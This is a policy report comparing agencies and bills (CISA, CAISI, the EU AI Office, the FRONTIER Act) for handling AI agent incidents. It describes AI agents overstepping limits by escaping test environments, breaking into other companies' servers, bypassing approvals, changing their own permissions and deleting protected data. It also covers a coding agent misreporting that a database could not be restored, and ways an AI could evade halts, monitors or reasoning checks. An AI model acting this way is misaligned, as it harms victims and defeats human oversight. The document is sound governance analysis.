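|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | The Food and Drug Administration can order a maker to stop distributing a dangerous device and tell users to stop using it | An office assistant that hospital staff use for paperwork is usually not a medical device |
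| Banks | Banks must report serious computer incidents within 36 hours, and their regulators can issue temporary orders that take effect at once | The order binds the bank and some people connected with it, but probably not the model's developer |
| Aviation | The Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, three days after a second fatal crash | The same model can keep running everywhere outside aviation |
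| Electricity | Utilities must report some cyber incidents within an hour, and the energy secretary can issue emergency orders to power companies | A special power to protect the grid from cyber attacks depends on a malicious act, which an agent's accident may not be |

Industry regulators know things an AI specialist would not. A bank examiner can say which payments must continue while the bank disconnects an agent, and an aviation inspector knows whether a plane can fly safely without a particular system. If an agent is confined to one regulated company, that industry's regulator may be the natural lead. The regulator could call CAISI to find out why the agent misbehaved, and CISA if the agent had broken into anything.

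Suppose a developer updates the model behind a popular AI agent, and the agent starts bypassing the approvals its users have set. A bank finds payments that nobody authorised, a hospital discovers that the agent has changed its own permissions, and an airline finds a similar problem in its booking system. Each industry's regulator might tell the organisations it oversees to switch the agent off, but none of them could make the developer withdraw the update. A furniture company using the same agent might never hear about the problem.

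Waymo is much easier to regulate because it builds the software, owns the cars and holds the permit. With AI agents, the developer, the customer and the victim are often three different organisations. Bank regulators can examine some companies that provide services to banks, which might let them inspect part of a developer's business, but using that power over an internal hacking test would be hard to justify. In the Hugging Face case, no industry regulator was obviously responsible, since the victim hosted AI models and the intruder came from a company that made them.

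New York's planned oversight of AI developers will rely mainly on safety plans and incident reports. Britain also has a gap, because its government decided in 2023 to leave AI to existing regulators, each applying common principles in its own field. No regulator is the obvious one to supervise a developer's internal tests.

Most industry regulators would also struggle to examine a frontier model. They have experience with software and sometimes find the exact fault. After a test car from Pony.ai hit a road divider in 2021, NHTSA traced the crash to small rounding errors that had made the driving system shut down, according to the California State Assembly. An engineer can correct a rounding error and check the result, but few regulators are likely to keep specialists who can do the same for a model's behaviour when they may see such an incident once a year.

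### A European regulator for the developers

The EU has put one body in charge of the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises their developers under the AI Act. The duties on new models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now:

- demand documents and information from a developer;
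- evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary, and appoint outside experts to help;
- require a developer to reduce a serious risk;
- restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled;
- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If an agent disabled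 its own monitoring but caused none of these harms, that would not count as a serious incident.

A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, sets deadlines for the first report. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. If the Hugging Face break-in counted as a serious breach, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report it, ten days before the deadline under California's law.

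The summer's incidents are the AI Office's first big test under its new powers. By mid-October it had begun asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the break-ins and whether they had affected organisations in the EU, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

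### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawmakers wanted scientists to be able to experiment without first satisfying rules meant for products. The agents escaped during tests, and some ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model. On a plain reading, the Act gives the Commission no authority over that model.

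People familiar with the Commission's plans answered this argument by telling Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, Stanciuc reports. The act offers some support for this view, since it requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that arise from "development" as well as from sale and use. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. A developer that ignored everything before release could hardly assess the risks of development properly.

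This reply works best for a model that was already on sale in Europe during the test, or for a new version of one. It works less well for a separate research model, because the duty to assess risk applies only to developers of models covered by the act. The Commission would have to show that the research model was part of a product's development or find a failure in how OpenAI managed the risks of its other models.

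Another possible reply is that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and Hugging Face's servers were in the real world. But the act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect data and check that the system meets the rules. OpenAI had planned no such trial, so it could argue that an accidental escape does not fit the definition. It would be odd for the law to cover a careful test outside a laboratory but not a careless one inside it that let the system escape, so the Commission would have a fair case for reading the act differently.

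Timing could be another obstacle, because the break-ins happened between April and July, before the Commission could impose fines. The companies might have to answer for failures that continued after 2 August, but they could object to penalties for what happened earlier. The Commission can avoid some of these objections by concentrating on how the companies test models now. That would also be more useful than fining them for the break-ins, since the main danger is another escape.

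### Emergency powers and slow procedures

The AI Office would be better equipped to investigate than the officials in Washington who had to ask OpenAI for its records by letter. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses to answer or supplies incorrect information, and it can examine the model itself and bring in experts to test it. These powers suit the weeks after an incident, when somebody has to establish why a model misbehaved and what the developer must change.

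Regulatory powers are much less suited to the first night of an incident. The Commission sent its questions more than ten weeks after OpenAI had publicly admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The delay was partly because the Commission's powers had not yet begun, and a second case might go faster. But the procedure still takes time, because it allows for dialogue with the company and requires the Commission to share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply before imposing a fine. Those protections are reasonable when a large penalty is at stake, but they are of little use to a hospital with a misbehaving AI agent on its servers.

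Market restrictions, like export controls, would not directly stop a test on a developer's own computers in the United States. But the threat of losing European sales might persuade the developer to stop anyway, much as Waymo paused freeway rides in states the DMV does not control.

California's rules for driverless cars contain a better emergency model, which the state adopted after a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. During the power cut, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the streets.

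Since July 2026, autonomous vehicle companies in California have had to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must be able to see what the car is doing. Local officials can also declare an area closed, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company that ignores the message could lose part or all of its permit. Officials can close an area without first diagnosing the software.

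Frontier developers do not need a permit to run a test, so an American regulator would need a new law to copy the whole arrangement. The AI Office could start by asking developers to commit, in the code of practice, to an emergency line staffed by someone who can halt an agent. If a victim did not know whose agents were on its servers, the office could call every developer's line the same night.

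## Would a new AI incident body do better?

A new body could combine expertise in AI models with the power to stop them, which no American agency does. But proposals for one often conflate three designs. A response agency would take calls at any hour and help contain an agent. An investigation board would work out afterwards what went wrong. A regulator with emergency powers would write rules for developers and could order them to switch a model off. The case for a new investigation board is fairly strong, but the case for a new response agency is weak, because it would take years to build and would duplicate much of what CISA does. The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator but give it almost no money, and officials could halt a model only if they found a risk of catastrophe.

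### Why one body would struggle to do all three jobs

All three would have been useful in July. A response agency could have matched Hugging Face's complaint with OpenAI's alert. A regulator could have decided whether OpenAI's tests were safe to resume on 7 July. Over the following months, a board could have found out why OpenAI's teams did not combine their warnings.

Investigating incidents and regulating developers require different relationships with the developer. Engineers speak more freely to an investigator who cannot fine their employer. A regulator that has accepted a company's safety plan is badly placed to investigate whether the plan was adequate.

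None of the main bills in Congress would create a response agency, and the government may not need one. It has dealt with a similar shortage of specialists before. Since the 1970s, the Energy Department and its predecessors have kept a team, now called the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, ready to find and disable nuclear devices. Most of its responders work regular jobs at the weapons laboratories and join the team for exercises and emergencies. An AI team could draw on CAISI, the NSA and the national laboratories in the same way, and work under whichever agency was leading.

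### How the transport board investigates

The usual model for an investigation board is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Congress created it in 1967 with close ties to the new Transportation Department. In 1974 Congress made it fully independent, reasoning that a board cannot investigate properly while attached to an agency whose decisions may have contributed to an accident. The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party.

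NTSB investigators can enter an accident site, take custody of the wreckage and flight recorders, and subpoena witnesses. Their work takes priority over other federal investigations. If the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, finds signs of an intentional crime, the FBI takes priority. This rule would suit AI incidents well because an accident board, unlike the FBI, would keep its full powers after a developer showed that nobody had ordered a break-in.

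The NTSB has only about 400 staff, so it borrows engineers from the airline, the manufacturer and the unions. They work under the board's direction, and lawyers and insurers may not take part. An AI board would also need to borrow engineers from the developer, and would need some way to stop the company from publicizing its own account. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash for releasing information about it without permission, though Tesla said it had already withdrawn.

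The board cannot fine anyone, ground an aircraft or order a repair. It publishes the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes. Claimants cannot use its report as evidence in a suit for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information.

The NTSB's inquiry into the January 2025 collision between an army helicopter and a passenger jet near Washington, which killed 67 people, shows the value of independence. According to Legisletter's *H.R. 7613*, the inquiry found that the Federal Aviation Administration had let helicopters fly as little as 75 feet from the path of landing jets and had ignored 13 years of monthly close calls. An investigator inside that agency would have found this hard to publish. Within about six weeks of the collision, before its final report, the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation to close the helicopter route, and the government accepted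 it. The NTSB had to rely on others for wider changes, and House committee leaders have since introduced a bill, the ALERT Act, to require many of those changes.

The NTSB's independence has limits. In May 2025 the White House removed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. But a statute establishes the board, so a president who wanted to abolish it would need Congress to agree. Congress periodically renews the board's authority, most recently for five years in the legislation described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Overwhelmingly Approves FAA Reauthorization Act*.

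### The cyber board that DHS dismissed

The Cyber Safety Review Board had no such protection. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022. It had about 15 members from federal agencies and private companies, who served alongside their regular jobs with support from CISA. The board could not issue subpoenas, so it relied on companies to share information voluntarily.

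Even so, the board produced one very effective report. In 2023 Chinese hackers stole email from senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud service. The board concluded in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft then tied part of its executives' pay to security. A credible body with no power to punish can evidently still change a large company's behavior by criticizing it publicly.

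The board did less well when its own department, DHS, was involved. Biden ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which a DHS intrusion-detection system had missed the hackers. The board instead reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and never published a report on SolarWinds. Officials said that others had already studied the attack thoroughly. They may have been right, but a board outside DHS would have had less reason to accept that explanation.

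In January 2025 the board was investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies. As the new administration took office, DHS dismissed everyone on its advisory committees, including the whole board, and the investigation ended without a report. The dismissal did not require a vote in Congress, because an executive order had created the board.

### What a board could do with an AI system

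Unlike crash investigators, an AI board could rerun the same model many times, changing one condition at a time to see what made it misbehave. The board would need computing power, and developers would need a legal duty to preserve the evidence, because they may otherwise delete logs after a few weeks or retrain the model.

The board would have to choose its cases. It could examine a few escapes in depth and look for patterns in brief reports on the others. It could also investigate incidents that government testers cause, such as the one AISI caused in July.

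A harder problem is who would act on an AI board's recommendations. The NTSB doesn't need enforcement power because the Federal Aviation Administration can turn its recommendations into rules. No federal regulator can do that for frontier AI developers. Until one can, an AI board would have to rely on publicity to get its advice followed, as the cyber board did with Microsoft. Publicity worked on Microsoft, which sells to the government, but it might not work on a developer that thinks its rivals are about to overtake it.

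### The FRONTIER Act's new under secretary

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a regulator of this kind. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive incident reports, register large developers and license outside verifiers. Large developers would have to name three points of contact, so officials would at least know whom to call.

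**Incident reports.** The bill counts four kinds of event as a "critical safety incident":

- somebody or something gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, subject to the same two conditions as in California's SB 53.

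A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Breaking the reporting rules could cost up to $1 million a day. Members of the public could also file confidential reports. The people who ran the German wiki could have used this channel, although the under secretary would be required to review only developers' reports.

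Unlike SB 53, the bill does not require death or injury for an incident to count as loss of control, but it does not define the term. If loss of control includes agents reaching the internet without permission, OpenAI's first report would have been due within days of what its staff saw in late May. If it covers only cases where control is extremely costly or impossible to regain, OpenAI might have had nothing to report even in July. Borrowing the October guidance's definition of a control incident would make the earlier report mandatory.

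The report would go to an office with no duty to warn anyone else, including CISA and the victim. The bill requires the under secretary to restrict access to people with a specific need to know. The office's only regular public account of incidents would be an annual summary, beginning in 2028, with the companies' names removed.

The commerce secretary, not the under secretary, could issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill does not exclude structured tests or require an incident first, so an order could have applied to OpenAI's research model during a test.

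But the threshold is high. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both but caused far less damage than that.

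A determined secretary might still have acted, because the bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, that includes a material risk that exists today, even if no disaster is expected soon. A cautious secretary would probably read "imminent" in the ordinary way and wait. The wording gives very little guidance to an official who has to decide overnight.

An order would be provisional at first and take effect as soon as the company received it. The secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger was too imminent. The company could then ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. If both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40. The provisional order would lapse on day 45 at the latest, so the secretary would have five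 days to replace it with a final one. Until then, the company could go to court only with a constitutional claim.

A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed only if the government makes a new finding. Each order has to state the conditions for lifting it, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not require. But the burden stays on the government, so if officials have not finished their analysis when the 90 days run out, the company can switch the model back on. California's freeway ban on Waymo puts the burden on the company instead.

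The secretary must consult the under secretary but may overrule the advice. The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This makes clear who is responsible for the most severe cases. But if Congress passed both bills, a shutdown order from Homeland Security on those grounds would be unenforceable unless the AI Kill Switch Act expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section.

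The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed, independent verifier. The verifier would see unredacted records, question staff and report at least every six months. Its work would also cover models that the company uses only internally. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the secretary.

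The under secretary could also demand a special assessment after an incident, the closest thing in the bill to an investigation. But the developer pays the verifier, which may have approved the safety measures that failed. The under secretary's rules on conflicts of interest would need to address this, perhaps by requiring a different firm after a serious incident. The NTSB avoids the problem because it does not certify aircraft.

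States could no longer make their own rules requiring developers to be transparent about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. Filing one federal report would be simpler than filing three state ones. State attorneys general could choose to receive copies and sue over violations.

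The bill's timing is a weakness because developers might not have to report to anyone for up to six months. The section displacing state laws would take effect immediately, while the under secretary would have 180 days to set up the federal reporting channel. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, questions whether it is wise to displace named state laws with a federal version that might not survive review. Congress could avoid the reporting gap by leaving each state duty in place until its federal replacement is working.

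### An office in a single line

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the only basis for the under secretary's post is one line in the bill's definitions. The bill sets aside no money, gives no special hiring authority, and allows fees only to cover the cost of registering developers. The earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have given most of these duties to CAISI, along with three years of much larger funding and permission to pay technical experts above normal government rates. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI.

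The new office would therefore have 180 days to write several sets of complex rules while it was still recruiting. The commerce secretary would appoint its head without a Senate vote. The post would be harder to abolish than the cyber board was, because a law would create it, but the head would have little protection after giving unwelcome advice.

The bill also dropped the earlier draft's protections for whistleblowers. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to both this and the bill's effect on state laws. An employee could lose their job for telling the under secretary about an incident. In the German wiki case, OpenAI's staff might have been the government's best source.

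Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent auditing of AI companies, was more positive, calling the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. That is a reasonable view of the auditing sections, which are much more detailed than anything about the first hours of an incident. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containment because of the Hugging Face break-in.

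The bill's text may change considerably. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full bill would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress.

### The Senate's competing plans

Senators have proposed several other bodies for this work. In late September a Republican objection blocked a bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, to create an AI Safety Board. The Senate often passes bills without a recorded vote if nobody objects, so a single senator can stop a bill from passing this way. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The board's name suggests something like the NTSB, but it could also be a committee that writes standards, so its value would depend on its powers and independence.

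That bill is easily confused with two others. In July, Warner also introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act, which would create an AI Risk Board at NIST. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have been promoting, would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department but no safety board.

| Proposal | Who would gain power | What they could do | Main gap in an incident |
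|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A new under secretary and the commerce secretary | Demand reports within 72 hours, license verifiers, suspend a model | Orders require a risk of catastrophe |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | Test advanced systems and demand code, weights or training data | Built around testing, not emergencies |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | A risk board at NIST, and the NSA | Keep a register and incident databases, test models before release | Misses models that a company never releases |
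| Cantwell's framework | NIST | Set standards, with government and outside testing | Enforcement still undecided |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has the toughest penalties for refusing to cooperate. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes fines of at least $1 million a day and a 90-day deadline to start the programme. PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview* says developers would have to take part in the testing. An investigator with a right to a model's weights could rerun a failed test without the company's permission. But the bill provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes. The Energy Department would also send Congress recommendations on oversight instead of regulating the companies itself.

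In September the two senators used the summer's incidents to press for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

Warner's July bill relies more on the intelligence agencies. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available. The bill's text (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines frontier models by the dangerous tasks they can perform, not by the computing used to train them. It would therefore cover a small but dangerous model that the FRONTIER Act would miss, though a company might find it harder to tell whether the law applied.

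Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a six-point framework on 7 October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that NIST would write standards covering loss of control and agents that escape from test environments. Government and outside groups would test models continuously, and developers would have to report safety incidents. The framework is not yet a bill, and a committee aide said civil or criminal penalties would be discussed later. The framework would give NIST more influence as a standard-setter but would not make it an emergency responder.

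A separate group of senators worked on a broader bill that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Their bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). House Speaker Mike Johnson was offering no legislation at that point (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*). A law creating a new body therefore looks unlikely before 2027, and setting up the body would take longer still.

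### How long new agencies take

Past experience varies a good deal, depending mostly on size, money and legal powers.

| Body | Decision to create it | Start of work | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Chemical Safety Board | Law of 1990 | January 1998 | It had no operating money for most of the 1990s |
| British Rail Accident Investigation Branch | Law of 2003, after a fatal crash in 1999 | October 2005 | It took six years from the crash |
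| Department of Homeland Security | Law of November 2002 | Most agencies joined in March 2003 | Federal auditors still listed parts of its management as high-risk in 2025 |
| CISA | Law of November 2018 | At once, from an existing part of DHS | In February 2021, after its deadline for reorganising, 57 of the 94 tasks in the last phase were unfinished |
| AISI | Government announcement in April 2023 | November 2023, as an institute | It started quickly but without a statute or any power over developers |

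The creation of the Department of Homeland Security is the standard cautionary example of reorganising in response to a crisis. The new department combined 22 agencies and about 170,000 employees. One of them, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), no longer reported directly to the president and lost some of its responsibility for preparing for disasters. When Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, officials were working from a national response plan less than a year old, and congressional investigators found confusion about who was in charge. Congress reversed part of the reorganisation in 2006.

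The merger did not cause all of FEMA's problems. FEMA had also performed badly after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was independent, and then improved under a new director while still independent. Leadership, money and practice seem to have mattered at least as much as its place in the government. An AI body would also be far smaller than DHS, with perhaps a few hundred staff, so CISA and the Chemical Safety Board are closer comparisons. CISA kept working during its reorganisation, but it already had staff, buildings and contacts, which a new AI incident agency would lack on its first day.

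### Competition for the same people

A new agency would bring together people who understand models, emergencies and the law. Working together every day would probably prepare them better than an annual joint exercise. The public would also have one number to call and one official to hold responsible.

However, a new agency would have to recruit its specialists from somewhere. The LessWrong essay on the under secretary's office lists Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, among the centre's recent departures. If a new agency hired a dozen of the remaining specialists, it could cripple CAISI before the agency was ready to take over. Higher pay would help, but government pay reforms are slow. Congress authorised a special system for hiring cybersecurity experts at DHS in December 2014, but the department did not launch it until November 2021.

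The shortage would affect an investigation board less, because it could borrow engineers for each case and take months over its work. The Chemical Safety Board runs on roughly $14 million a year, not much more than Congress gives CAISI. A response agency needs specialists on duty every night, even when there are no incidents. A regulator could start small if it could get technical advice from CAISI, as the earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have allowed.

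A new agency would not automatically be in charge either. The FBI, CISA and the NSA would keep their present duties, under laws and directives that do not mention the new agency. The bills already give power to different departments. The AI Kill Switch Act is before the Homeland Security Committee and gives its emergency power to the Department of Homeland Security. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and gives its power to the Commerce Department. Committees tend to defend the agencies they oversee, so Congress could easily create a new office without taking any duty away from an old one, which would leave the hospital in Texas or the engineer at OpenAI with one more agency to choose from when they need to call for help.

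## Which body fits which kind of incident?

Every candidate has a serious gap in capacity, authority or fit, but how much each gap matters depends on the incident. For example, a body with no power over developers can still lead the response if the developer has already stopped its model. The table rates the candidates under the law as of early December 2026. It includes the Commerce Department as a whole because its export controls are the closest thing the US government has to a shutdown power.

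| Candidate | Technical capacity | Legal authority | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Strong on models, but small and with no known night shift | None over developers | Good for finding out why a model misbehaved, poor for emergencies |
| AISI (Britain) | Strong on models, with far more money and computing power than CAISI | None over developers | Similar to CAISI, but inside the department that would probably lead |
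| CISA | Strong on networks, with few known model specialists and a depleted staff | Can give orders to civilian agencies but not to companies | Good for victims, weak with developers |
| FBI | Strong on tracing intruders | Warrants and subpoenas while it suspects a crime | Good for unexplained break-ins, poor for accidents |
| NSA and Cyber Command | Strong on networks, with good access to models | Broad abroad, narrow at home | Good for foreign servers and hostile states |
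| Industry regulators | Know their industry but rarely AI models | Can often order the companies they supervise to stop | Good if the incident stays inside one industry |
| Commerce Department | Can ask CAISI | Can restrict who receives a model | Usable against a released model, poorly suited to internal tests |
| European AI Office | Can appoint outside experts | Can demand information and take a model off the EU market | Good for the months after an incident, slow at the start |
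| A new US body | None yet | None yet | Depends on the design Congress chooses |

### A test model in another company's network

Suppose a freight company in Ohio finds an intruder on its servers late on a Saturday night. The intruder is an unreleased AI model that left a developer's test environment in California two days earlier, much as OpenAI's agents did in July. Neither company knows the other is involved.

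In the first hours, the freight company has to lock the intruder out without destroying the evidence. CISA can help if the company asks, and the FBI can start tracing the connection. Someone should also ask every frontier developer to search its records for traffic to the freight company's addresses, since the developer whose system was responsible might discover that long before an outside investigator could. No federal body is required to make these requests. CAISI knows whom to ask at the five developers with which it has known testing agreements, but Meta is not among them. Meta had announced a containment failure of its own by late August, according to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute.

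Once a developer recognises the traffic as its own, it will probably stop the test. Over the next few days, officials need to confirm that every copy has stopped, look for other victims and find out how dangerous the model is. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists questions that would help, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the model had, and how much effort it took to regain control. CAISI could interpret the answers but could not demand them. Even if the state reporting laws covered the incident, they would not help much, because they require little more than the date and a brief summary.

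Over the following months, someone has to establish the cause and decide whether the model can safely run again. No federal body clearly has either job. After the Hugging Face break-in, a coalition of AI policy and research leaders had to write to the administration to ask for an independent investigation (MacKenzie, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*).

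Congress could do part of the investigating. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies over the summer's incidents. When they take control of the House in January, their committees will be able to subpoena a developer's logs without suspecting a crime, which most of the other bodies considered here cannot do. But a committee cannot order a company to keep a model switched off, and few committees have staff who can read the logs.

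CISA is best placed to lead in this scenario. Most of the urgent work is on the victim's side, and CISA can begin it before anyone knows where the intruder came from. The FBI is a close second until the developer shows that nobody ordered the break-in. After that, CISA would need CAISI's help to question the developer, and neither agency could compel it to answer.

### A popular agent that destroys data

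In the second scenario, a developer updates an AI agent that thousands of firms use to organise their files. The agent starts deleting records it classifies as redundant, including backups that its users have told it to leave alone. A law firm loses its case files and a hospital loses a week of test results.

The developer has to halt the agent or return customers to the previous version within hours. If some customers reach the model through a separate cloud company, that company would have to act too. Everyone else needs a warning to cancel the agent's passwords and disconnect any backups it can still reach. CISA can send that warning widely and knows whom to call at hospitals and water utilities, but it may struggle to reach a small law firm that has never heard of the agency.

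Stopping the cause can be much faster than repairing the damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty software update after less than 80 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, and Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights days later. That was an ordinary software fault. If an AI agent deleted different files at each firm, the damage would vary more, and a single repair might not work for everyone.

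Customers would recover faster if they could undo the agent's actions one by one. Nextgov's *When AI agents go rogue, the federal government needs reversible resilience* (2025) recommends that federal agencies be able to reverse particular changes to files and databases without restoring whole systems. It also recommends recording everything an agent does, including the prompts it receives and the tools it uses. These records are useful because the agent's own account may be unreliable. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database and wrongly told him he could not restore it.

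Over the next few days, officials would have to decide which organisations need help first and whether the previous version has the same flaw. Industry regulators could be very useful here. A bank regulator, for example, could give banks extra time to file reports while they rebuild their records.

The developer would usually have good reason to cooperate, since its customers are the victims. If it refused to withdraw the agent, the Commerce Department could try to use export controls, as it did against Anthropic's Mythos. According to Lawfare, the government acted over a vulnerability that Anthropic claimed many openly available models shared. The precedent shows that Washington can get a released model switched off quickly, but also that it might do so for a disputed reason.

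The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could ask a court for a temporary order if it believed the developer was treating customers unfairly. This route is untested, and Johnson found no clear answer in existing law on how to hold companies responsible for what their agents do. In Europe, the AI Office could order the model off the market. That would suit its powers much better than investigating an internal test.

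CISA would therefore be best placed to lead as long as the developer cooperates. If the developer refuses, the Commerce Department has the more useful power. In the following months, regulators and courts would deal with compensation and examine why the update passed its tests, while CAISI could try to reproduce the behaviour.

### What every halt depends on

Both incidents end when the developer turns its model off. Even if Congress let an agency order a halt, the company's engineers would have to carry it out. Officials could in theory have a data centre's power cut instead, but this would also disrupt every other customer there and might not stop copies of the model running elsewhere.

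OpenAI described its own halt system in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks the jobs that use models across the company's research computers and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works:

1. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in each job.
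2. If a job has to stop, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

A halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all the requests it covers until the service works again. Gruetzemacher recommends the same principle for any automatic shutdown mechanism, because an AI system could otherwise escape a halt by disabling the mechanism.

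OpenAI's shutdown system should prevent a repeat of July, when the company reported a full shutdown and found another version in use six days later. The system already covers all research on frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research. The company has separate means of shutting down the services its customers use. It has also made escapes less likely. It now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if its monitors detect that a model has got online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

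However, the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor decides to stop the job. In July, OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to the break-in. It did not seem to know that the agents had built a message board and worked together on the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, including its checks on models' written reasoning, but a model does not always write down what it is doing.

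A halt also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the agent installed an ordinary program on the freight company's server, that program can keep running after the model has stopped. The developer may not know it exists, so the victim still needs CISA's help after a successful halt.

A lead agency needs to know before an incident who at each developer can stop a job and how long that takes. A legal power to order a halt would help if the company disagreed, but it would not speed up a slow halt system.

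### Copies that no developer can reach

Control Room works because each job has to get the model's output through OpenAI's software. A copy of the model running on someone else's computers with different software would bypass that step, so it would keep running even if OpenAI stopped all of its own jobs.

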